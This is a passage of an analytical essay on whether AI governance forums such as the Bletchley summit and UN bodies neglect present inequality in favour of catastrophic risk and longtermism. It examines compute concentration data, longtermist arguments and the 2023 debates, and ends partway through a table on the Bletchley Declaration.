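# Do Global AI Governance Forums Neglect Present Inequality in Favour of Safety and Longtermism?

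## The charge, the forums and the inequality at issue

Since 2023 governments have set up several international forums to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and how to govern it. They include a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, a process that the G7 group of rich democracies named after Hiroshima, and a set of United Nations (UN) bodies. Critics soon objected to the summits and the G7 process. In its strongest form, their charge is that a few rich countries and the companies that build the technology are deciding what the world should fear from AI, and have put catastrophes that may never happen ahead of the discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour that exist now. These critics say that most of the people who bear those harms have no part in the decision, and they attribute these priorities to the ideas and money of a movement concerned with the far future.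 They argue that the UN, where every state has a seat, would do better.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help. *Existential risk* is narrower, covering only human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Present harms* are those AI already causes, including discrimination and fabricated images. The *Global South* means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, which some writers call the Global Majority. *Capacity-building* means helping countries build the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use, test and govern AI.

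### Four claims in one charge

The charge combines four claims that need different evidence. One of them, the exclusion claim, is that most countries and affected groups have no seat or no influence in these forums. Seats are easy to check from guest lists, signatures and membership rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a count by the UN's trade and development body in which 118 countries play no part in the major discussions. Influence is harder to establish because it depends on who drafted a text, whose amendments survived and whether any money followed. Evidence against the claim would therefore have to show that countries outside the G7 changed an outcome, not just that they attended. The claim also covers groups within countries that do attend. A data labeller in Kenya, for example, gains little from her government's invitation unless its delegates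 bring up her working conditions.

The agenda claim is that the forums discuss and act on catastrophic risk more than present inequality. It can be tested against declarations, session programmes and funded commitments, but the results may differ. Negotiators can mention bias and poverty in a preamble while directing every concrete measure at testing frontier models, so commitments should count for more than how often a text mentions each topic.

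Some topics also concern both safety and present inequality. In December 2025 hackers used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to attack government agencies in Mexico. They stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Misuse of frontier models is a standard AI safety topic, but this attack also harmed people in a developing country. Similarly, the Scientific Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Testing safety only in English would leave speakers of those languages with weaker protection, so safety work can also address inequality if it covers their languages.

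The displacement claim is that concern about catastrophic risk draws attention or money away from present harms. This is a causal claim, so a meeting that dwells on catastrophe does not prove it. Experiments could support it if people cared less about biased software after reading about extinction. Budgets could support it if spending on present harms fell because spending on catastrophic risk rose. The evidence would count against it if concern for both rose together, or if the money for catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to something unrelated, such as defence research.

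The motive claim is that longtermist ideas or funders explain the forums' priorities. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Good evidence for the claim would be a traceable link, such as a grant that paid for an adviser whose wording then appeared in a communiqué. Showing that such funders worked near a government is not enough, since governments had other reasons to act, including national security and the rapid progress of AI models. Proving or disproving the claim would also settle less than its prominence suggests, because a risk may be real whoever paid for the research on it, and a sincere official can still draw up a lopsided agenda.

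None of the four claims entails another. For example, seven rich governments could spend a whole meeting on child safety, while a meeting of 193 governments could be entirely about loss of control over AI systems. The displacement claim is especially important to the critics' case because it implies that concern about catastrophe leaves somebody else worse off. Without it, the critics could justify a longer agenda, but not necessarily less work on catastrophic risk.

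### The forums

The forums differ mainly in who may attend. A limited-membership forum chooses its members or guests, while a universal forum is open to every UN member state.

| Forum | Founder and year | Who may attend | Does the output bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi; Geneva to come) | United Kingdom, 2023 | Governments, companies and others whom the host invites | No |
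| G7 Hiroshima Process | G7 under Japan's presidency, 2023 | G7 members and the European Union, with partners they admit | No |
| UN Global Digital Compact | UN member states, 2024 | All 193 member states, as negotiators | No |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 40 appointed experts | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly, 2025 | All 193 member states, with companies, civil society and researchers | No |

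In the UN track, the Global Digital Compact is an agreement on digital cooperation, the Global Dialogue is a meeting, and the Scientific Panel is a small expert body, although a universal organisation created it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Panel's 40 members as coming from all five UN regions. They serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution (United Nations, 2026). A country whose citizen sits on the Panel therefore has no diplomatic representative there. The Panel also does not regulate anything. UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific, with governments free to use its findings when they make policy.

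None of these forums can make binding law, so a country that stays outside one loses influence less directly. Governments and companies may later adopt a voluntary standard that only a few countries helped to write, and this is the serious form of the exclusion claim. Inviting every country does not settle it. The Scientific Panel warns that countries without their own AI infrastructure or testing capacity may miss the chance to shape governance frameworks and influence emerging global standards. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, directed the complaint about concentrated power at the UN itself.

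### Three kinds of inequality

"Inequality" has at least three meanings in this debate, and both critics and defenders of the forums switch between them without saying so. One is the *AI divide*, the gap between countries in computing power, skills, data, access to AI and influence over how it is built. According to the Scientific Panel, a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may gain the use of AI but lose practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also complains that large AI companies already capture value from these countries by extracting their data and processing it abroad into training material.

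Inequality within countries concerns discrimination, labour and income. The vast majority of people targeted by deepfake pornography (sexual images or videos fabricated with AI) are women, and the Scientific Panel also cites growing evidence that badly designed or tested systems contribute to discriminatory outcomes. Its evidence on jobs is mixed. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The same technology can evidently have different effects under different labour-market institutions, so much of the remedy lies with national governments.

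The third meaning is unequal voice in making the rules, both among states and between states and companies. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the Scientific Panel concludes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release are made inside those firms. Including every government in a forum would not by itself change who makes any of those decisions. Nor would it give a voice to people whose governments ignore them.

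Reducing one kind of inequality can leave another unchanged or make it worse. When a poor country attracts a large data centre, its share of the world's computing power rises and the AI divide narrows a little. But the World Bank warns that exclusive contracts between governments and data-centre operators may secure electricity for the centres while leaving nearby communities with more power cuts and higher bills.

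Generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). On those figures, a forum that put job losses first would be addressing a problem that is for now larger in rich countries. But the percentages understate what some poorer countries could lose. The World Bank singles out data entry, customer service and transcription, which once gave developing countries a way into the global services economy and are now even better suited to AI than they were to offshoring.

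The claim that the forums neglect inequality therefore cannot be tested until it is clear which inequality is meant. Capacity-building mainly addresses the gap between countries. It may do nothing for a job applicant whom a biased program rejects, and she may live in a country that attends every summit.

### What the figures on the AI divide measure

The most quoted figure on the AI divide concerns computing power, which developers need to train and run large models. According to the Scientific Panel, the United States housed 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. These shares evidently come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. They searched public sources for systems that began operating with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time,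 then added up the theoretical maximum speed of each system's chips and grouped the totals by country.

The data run only to March 2025 and cover an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, although Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative. The shares show where the machines are located, not who owns or uses them. For example, a researcher in Nairobi can rent time on a cluster in Virginia.

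Newer estimates put the American share about where it was and the Chinese share lower. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI chips since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). Chinese companies owned a still smaller share, just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI elsewhere puts at roughly a third of China's total, with wide uncertainty. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own an estimated 71% of the world total, so computing power is concentrated in a few firms as much as in a few countries.

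Pilz and colleagues place Britain, Germany and Japan, with what they call marginal roles, in the remaining tenth of the Panel's figures, so that tenth is not the share of the Global South alone. Only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none, according to the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies. Africa and South America have almost no such centres. The widest gap in computing power is between two countries and everyone else, and one of the two, China, calls itself a developing country. A second gap separates the few dozen countries with some capacity from the large majority with none.

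Another common figure concerns the ability to respond when something goes wrong. The World Bank reports that high-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, which handle attacks on computer networks. Only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international network in the field. In November 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, shortened this to 500 teams in high-income countries against six in low-income ones, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

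The short version compares teams with countries, which exaggerates the contrast. SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reports that the network also admits corporate teams, including those of Google, Airbus and Samsung. If the 500 are members of the same network, as seems likely, a rich country's total can grow whenever another large company joins, while a poor country counts once however many teams it has. The numbers also appear to date from the World Bank's *Digital First Responders* (2024), and they measure readiness for cyberattacks in general, with or without AI. A fairer comparison still shows a large gap. The World Bank classes roughly 25 countries as low-income, so about three in four of them have no team in the network. This gap is an inequality in safety, so it is hard to place in a debate that treats safety and inequality as opposing concerns.

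The broadest figure is the number of people who do not use the internet, which the ITU (2025) estimated at 2.2 billion in 2025, down from 2.3 billion the year before, with 6 billion online. The ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) reports that most of those offline live in low- and middle-income countries, and that mobile broadband coverage is nearly universal. Lack of a signal explains only a small part of the number, and the ITU points to persistent gaps in quality and affordability. The estimate does not measure AI use, and a connection is only a first step towards benefiting from AI. The Scientific Panel separates access from adoption, the stage at which people and organisations build AI into their work. Adoption takes skills, usable data and money to reorganise, and a clinic with a good connection may lack all three.

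## Long-term risk and present harm before the summits, to 2023

A country without a data centre or an incident response team has a measurable problem today. By contrast, the best-known argument for prioritising catastrophic risks is mostly about people who do not exist yet. Philosophers began developing that argument two decades before governments met to discuss AI. Researchers who studied bias and exploited labour objected to it, and by the spring of 2023 the two sides were arguing publicly.

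### The longtermist argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that if each star in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that humanity delayed settling them. He concluded that, for anyone who wants the greatest total well-being, reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology faster. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades, whereas extinction would prevent all of those future lives. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

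Bostrom made a similar case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), but this one does not depend on space travel. He assumes that a typical life has positive value, that two such lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value is the same whenever the person lives and whether or not they exist yet. His empirical premises are that Earth may remain habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people at a time could live on it sustainably. That would make 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. He compares actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

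With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, an action that lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives in expectation, even though it will almost certainly make no difference. Bostrom does the same calculation for a future of digital minds with 10⁵² lives. He assumes a 1% chance that this estimate is correct and a risk reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, and gets a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His inputs actually give 10³⁰. His conclusion is the same with either figure, although they differ by a factor of ten billion, which is a good reason to be wary of such calculations. Bostrom calls the resulting advice, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb, and accepts that there are other moral ends.

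In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that our impact on the far future matters more than anything else about what we do today. They define the far future as beginning about a century after a decision. Their claim is bolder than ordinary longtermism, which treats the far future as one key priority, so a person can accept ordinary longtermism and reject the strong version.

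Strong longtermism also requires that people today can change the far future in ways they can foresee, but most effects fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some conditions persist once the world enters them, such as extinction, or permanent control by a superintelligent AI or by a dictator who uses AI to crush every rival. The AI examples also help with a weakness in Bostrom's case. People who see no loss in future people never existing may not mind extinction for their sake, but can still care how well future people live if they do exist.

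Greaves and MacAskill then compare spending on AI safety with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would cut this risk by 1%, or one in 100,000 in absolute terms. The table shows the resulting benefit under each of their three estimates of the number of future people. The row for people alive today applies the same probabilities to 8 billion lives and assumes the catastrophe kills everyone.

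| Spending and whom it counts | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| AI safety, 10²⁴ future people (main estimate) | 1 trillion |
| AI safety, 10¹⁸ future people (low estimate) | 1 million |
| AI safety, 10¹⁴ future people (restricted estimate) | 100 |
| AI safety, 8 billion people alive today | 0.008 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 |

With these probabilities, AI safety saves more lives than bednets for the same money only if future people are counted. Among people alive today, bednets save about three times as many. This ranking depends on the 0.1% estimate, which Greaves and MacAskill chose as a cautious figure. They report that expert estimates tend to fall between 1% and 10%. At 1%, AI safety would save 0.08 living people per $100, about three times as many as bednets. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide such estimates.

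Their conclusion also applies to the money available at the time. In 2021 they could name only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise distinguish the minimal form that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, and do not decide between them.

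### The case from people alive today

Concern about catastrophe does not require any of this philosophy. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive, the expected toll is 8 million deaths. A policy that cut that risk by a tenth would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

The expected toll depends heavily on the probability. At one in a million it falls to 8,000, and many other causes would have a stronger claim on public money. Longtermist estimates remain large even when the probabilities are much smaller. In Bostrom's example, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million expected lives, of which people alive today account for only 80. A reduction a thousand times smaller would still be worth 100,000 lives.

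In 2003, Bostrom had considered how bad extinction would be if we owed nothing to people who will never exist, and if nobody then alive would live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he put in the same range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease. On these assumptions, reducing existential risk would be very important but would not override everything else.

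In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley work out what a government should do for its living citizens. They argue that the longtermist case "overshoots" as a guide for democracies, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today that voters would not accept, for tiny reductions in risk. They rely instead on standard cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

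Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of disaster over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley describe a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They discount this at 7% a year for a decade, which leaves $646 billion, more than the package would cost even when only American lives are counted.

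On these figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the ten-year risk that Shulman and Thornley assume. If the true risk were ten times lower, the package would have to remove a third of it, which would be difficult. If it were more than thirty times lower, even eliminating it would not justify the cost. Shulman and Thornley chose inputs unfavourable to their case. On the values they consider more reasonable, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

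Little of the money is for AI. Shulman and Thornley allot most of it to protection against pandemics and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. That $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the ten-year risk by about one in 65,000. This is a small reduction, but the evidence is thinner than for the pandemic measures. Shulman and Thornley can justify those from outbreaks as bad as COVID-19 alone, and they call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

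Shulman and Thornley's method is poorly suited to a debate about inequality because it values safety by what citizens are willing to pay for it, and poorer people can pay less. A government in a low-income country that ran the same analysis would put a lower value on each life and so fund fewer precautions, although a catastrophe would be just as deadly for its citizens. They suggest that countries could share the costs, but this would help poor countries only if rich ones paid most of them.

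### Tiny probabilities and the living poor

Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, yet many people would save the thousand. Philosophers call a theory that always favours such gambles "fanatical", and Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

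They reply that the alternatives also have strange results. In a chain of gambles where each offers a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize, a theory that avoids fanaticism must at some point reject the slightly smaller chance, however large the prize. They also estimate that a society which spends $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is far higher than one in a trillion. People already take precautions against risks of one in a million, such as the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. For a donor who gives $10,000, the chance falls to about one in ten billion, and they are less sure how to answer the objection. Since governments decide for whole societies, the objection is weaker against a national safety programme than against a private donation.

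A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows whether one in 100,000 is close to the truth. Greaves and MacAskill give assumptions under which they would be wrong: 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% risk of AI catastrophe, and a billion dollars of spending that removes only 0.001% of that risk. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets. They consider this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that this is contentious. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated, and opens his series with Bostrom's calculation.

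Critics also object that accepting the argument means abandoning people who need help now. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, raised this objection in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published by Truthdig in June 2023. Torres compared the 1.3 billion people in multidimensional poverty with Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ possible digital people, and concluded that longtermist reasoning permits neglecting or even harming people alive today.

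The charge of neglect has a basis in the texts. Greaves and MacAskill say that a philanthropist does more good in expectation by funding AI safety than by reducing poverty in the developing world, and that a graduate does more good as a safety researcher than as a development economist. The charge of harm is weaker, because their main comparison requires a long-term option that does no net harm in the near future, and they deny that their argument would justify atrocities. In *against longtermism*, vmasrani (2020) complained that an earlier draft told readers to ignore the next 100 to 1,000 years. In the 2021 text, Greaves and MacAskill call their claim comparative, meaning that near-term benefits may be large but those available for the far future are many times larger.

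Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the duty to help the far future does not depend on utilitarianism. When the stakes are very high and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor, they think any plausible morality requires an option close to the best. But the sacrifice they weigh is mainly the giver's. If a donor moves money from bednets to AI safety, the harm falls on a child in a malarial region who had no part in the choice. They concede that none of their examples of such a duty, which include voting and fighting in a war, involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, as a decision about an aid budget can.

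### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, the letter drew on "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper about the dangers of large language models, and several of the paper's authors were appalled.

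Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism for the emphasis on hypothetical risks and called it dangerous to be distracted by an imagined utopia or apocalypse. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants under digital border surveillance, gig workers, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of AI models. They called for regulation requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products do.

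This short statement already contains all four claims that critics would later make against the summits, with varying support. The claim about the letter's agenda is the easiest to check, and "none" goes too far. The letter proposed watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media, a measure its critics also supported, and it warned of disruption to democracy. But it offered little for data workers or migrants, so the complaint about its priorities stands. The statement gives no evidence that attention to hypothetical risks reduces attention to present ones, which researchers later tested in experiments. A pause also would not obviously have hurt the people on the critics' list, since it would have temporarily stopped companies from building larger models without taking money from work on bias.

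Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, soon developed the claim about motive into a fuller theory. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to re-engineer human beings with technology, for example, and effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good. Torres wrote in Truthdig that these movements overlap in people and ideas and share a vision of a vast, technologically perfected future. Torres and Gebru think this vision is a central reason companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad abilities that match or exceed those of humans.

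*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute DAIR, traces the outlook to twentieth-century eugenics. It argues that the tradition's discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups while talk of "safety" helps developers evade accountability. It also argues that developers can use standard methods to test a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces this engineering argument.

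The engineering argument does not depend on the history, and many people who worry about extinction would accept it. The history is weaker as an explanation of policy. Torres assigns the same worldview to "doomers", who want to stop AGI, and "accelerationists", who want it as soon as possible. If the same ideas can lead to a pause or a race, we cannot tell which an official will support from knowing that she holds them. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asked whether the label is informative at all. Torres also grants that Microsoft and Google pursue profit, which could account for much of their behaviour without any theory of the far future. The TESCREAL theory does identify real connections among donors, institutes and founders, which a later critic could follow to a government. One example is the influence of longtermist funders on the British summit.

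A warning issued in May 2023 was shorter than earlier ones and had more powerful signatories. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The sentence does not mention future generations, so both longtermists and people who feared only for their own children could sign it. A signature is therefore poor evidence of the signatory's motives.

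### Attempts to bridge the divide

Some researchers had been trying to prevent this quarrel for years. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh observed that there seemed to be two separate communities, one working on immediate challenges and the other on less certain long-term ones, and proposed to bridge them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, replied that the two labels were part of the problem because they combine four different questions: whether researchers study current or much more advanced AI, whether they study immediate or distant effects, whether they prefer well-understood or speculative problems, and whether they consider effects of every size or only extreme ones.

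These choices can combine in unexpected ways. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices caused by today's algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. They warn that researchers may neglect this question because it concerns both existing technology and the distant future, and so belongs to neither camp. The labels also lead people to rebut claims their opponents have not made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once objected to Bostrom by citing a survey showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not assume that it was coming soon.

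Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, were more concerned with political influence. They warned that if the two groups fought over policymakers' attention as if it were a fixed sum, governments would see them as rival interest groups and listen to neither. They cite three precedents: the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering; nanotechnology, where a public feud in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature; and missile defence, where scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty. Three hand-picked cases cannot prove that unity works, but the events of 2023 looked much like the kind of feud they had warned about.

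Their remedy, the "incompletely theorized agreement", comes from constitutional law. People settle on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it, as states did in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Mandatory testing of AI models could be such a measure, since one supporter may want it to catch racial bias and another to catch dangerous capabilities. This approach works where both sets of reasons favour the same rule. It helps much less with dividing a budget, because money spent on one purpose is not available for another.

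Atoosa Kasirzadeh went further and questioned whether long-term risk and present harm are separate. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which appeared two months after the first summit, contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligent AI causes one overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms that people usually call ethical or social risks build up until they pass a critical threshold. If so, work to curb surveillance or disinformation might also reduce existential risk.

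The hypothesis shows how the two agendas could overlap, though it does not establish how likely such a collapse is. It also makes present harms important because they could contribute to that collapse. A woman whose face appears in fabricated pornography has been wronged whether or not this brings civilisation nearer to collapse, and the critics would still think a forum had its priorities wrong if it acted on her case only for the sake of the long term.

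Nearly all these mediators worked at European universities, mostly Oxford or Cambridge, and they were mainly reconciling two groups of scholars in rich countries. In *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), Marie-Therese Png instead described three roles for people from the Global South in AI governance: challenging arrangements that exclude them, interpreting risks with knowledge of local conditions and history, and offering alternative forms of governance, such as cooperation among Southern countries. She did not think an invitation alone was enough. Countries that interpret risks help decide what counts as one, and they might well include both a biased welfare system and an unsafe frontier model.

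## The safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, 2023 to 2024

The British government mentioned existential risk only in passing when it published its plans for regulating AI in March 2023. On 1 and 2 November that year, it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of frontier AI.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak seems to have taken up the subject after hearing from the companies. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies on two people with knowledge of the meeting, he surprised them by asking why they had signed the statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit, and they agreed to let a new government task force test their models before release.

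Britain settled on safety as the subject of the Bletchley summit before most of its guests could comment on it. Bletchley Park's announcement of the venue, *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November*, had already described the talks as being about safety "at the frontier of AI technology" when formal discussions with other countries began in early September. In October, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak wanted other governments to agree that the technology could do "catastrophic harm".

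### The guest list

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to plan the summit, said there would be about 100 attendees because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 people came. The official attendee list, *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), names 27 governments besides the host, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and seven multilateral organisations, including the UN. The table counts the governments, including Britain's, by World Bank income group for 2023–24.

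| Region | Governments at Bletchley | Of which high-income |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 9 | 8 |
| South, East and South-East Asia | 7 | 3 |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | 4 | 3 |
| Africa | 3 | 0 |
| North America | 2 | 2 |
| Oceania | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 18 |

High-income countries made up almost two-thirds of the governments present, although they are roughly a third of UN members. Of Africa's 54 UN members, only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended. Rwanda was the only low-income country there. Brazil was the only Latin American government listed as attending, though Chile also signed the summit's declaration. 165 UN members were absent.

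The UK government told Parliament after the summit that the 28 governments behind the declaration represented a majority of the world's population and economy. This is correct, but more than half of the people in those countries live in China and India. The summit included most of the largest developing countries, among them Indonesia and Brazil, but almost none of the small, poor ones.

Half of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The only African firm was Rise Networks, from Nigeria. The 46 academic and civil society organisations included no trade unions, and only six were based outside Europe and North America, among them the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina.

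The list was more balanced between the two sides of the dispute over long-term risk. At least six of the organisations work mainly on catastrophic risk, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. About as many are known for work on present harms, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Some people who feared catastrophe were also left outside. *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) describes protesters at the gate who wanted a pause in AI development.

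### What a seat was worth

The first day consisted mostly of eight roundtables, whose conclusions the host published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023). Four dealt with risks. Three of those covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth covered a wide range of issues, including online crime, elections and global inequality. The eight chairs came from Britain (two), Canada, Singapore, China and three American or US-based organisations. None came from Africa, Latin America or India.

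Some attendees felt they had little influence. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit Real ML who worked in Bangalore, told Perrigo that most of the consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us" and asked why civil society at a global meeting was mostly American and British. She was speaking about campaigners, and governments may have had more influence. There is no public record of who drafted the declaration or whose amendments survived, so the influence of Kenya or Indonesia on the text is unknown.

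On the second day, a smaller group of countries and companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing frontier models. In its statement on testing, the UK government said that governments would see to external evaluations of models "developed within their countries" and work with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Since few countries have a frontier developer, most of the countries at Bletchley would have to rely on tests run by others. For example, a hospital in Lagos may use an American model, but the Nigerian government gained no right to have it tested in Yoruba or to see the results.

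Unlike absent countries, each guest country could have a representative on the panel advising a new report on the science of AI safety. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, which became the International AI Safety Report. Rwanda therefore had a small but regular part in deciding which risks the report would describe.

The host's own influence was limited too. In the summer of 2023 British officials asked the companies for the weights of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The companies refused. TIME reports that officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They also did not want to antagonise the companies and risk losing access to the models. There was a large inequality between the companies and all the governments at Bletchley, as well as among the governments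 themselves. If a G7 government with £100 million for its task force could not get the weights from three companies, inviting more guests to the summit would probably not have secured them either.

### What the Declaration mentions and what it sets in motion

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) on the first day. Critics and defenders can both quote from it because the signatories mention nearly every concern about AI. The table separates the concerns they raised from the work they planned.

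| Subject | What the signatories wrote | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, fairness, human rights, privacy | These need to be addressed, with "necessity and urgency" | None of their own; they welcome efforts in existing forums |
| Housing, jobs, health, education, justice | AI is already in use here and poses significant risks | None specific |
| Developing countries | They welcome policies that "could help" these countries build capacity | None specific |
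| Inclusion | Cooperation "should endeavour" to involve many partners, "as appropriate" | A continuing global dialogue |
| Frontier AI | There is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared evidence on risks, national safety policies, tools for testing, a research network, more summits |

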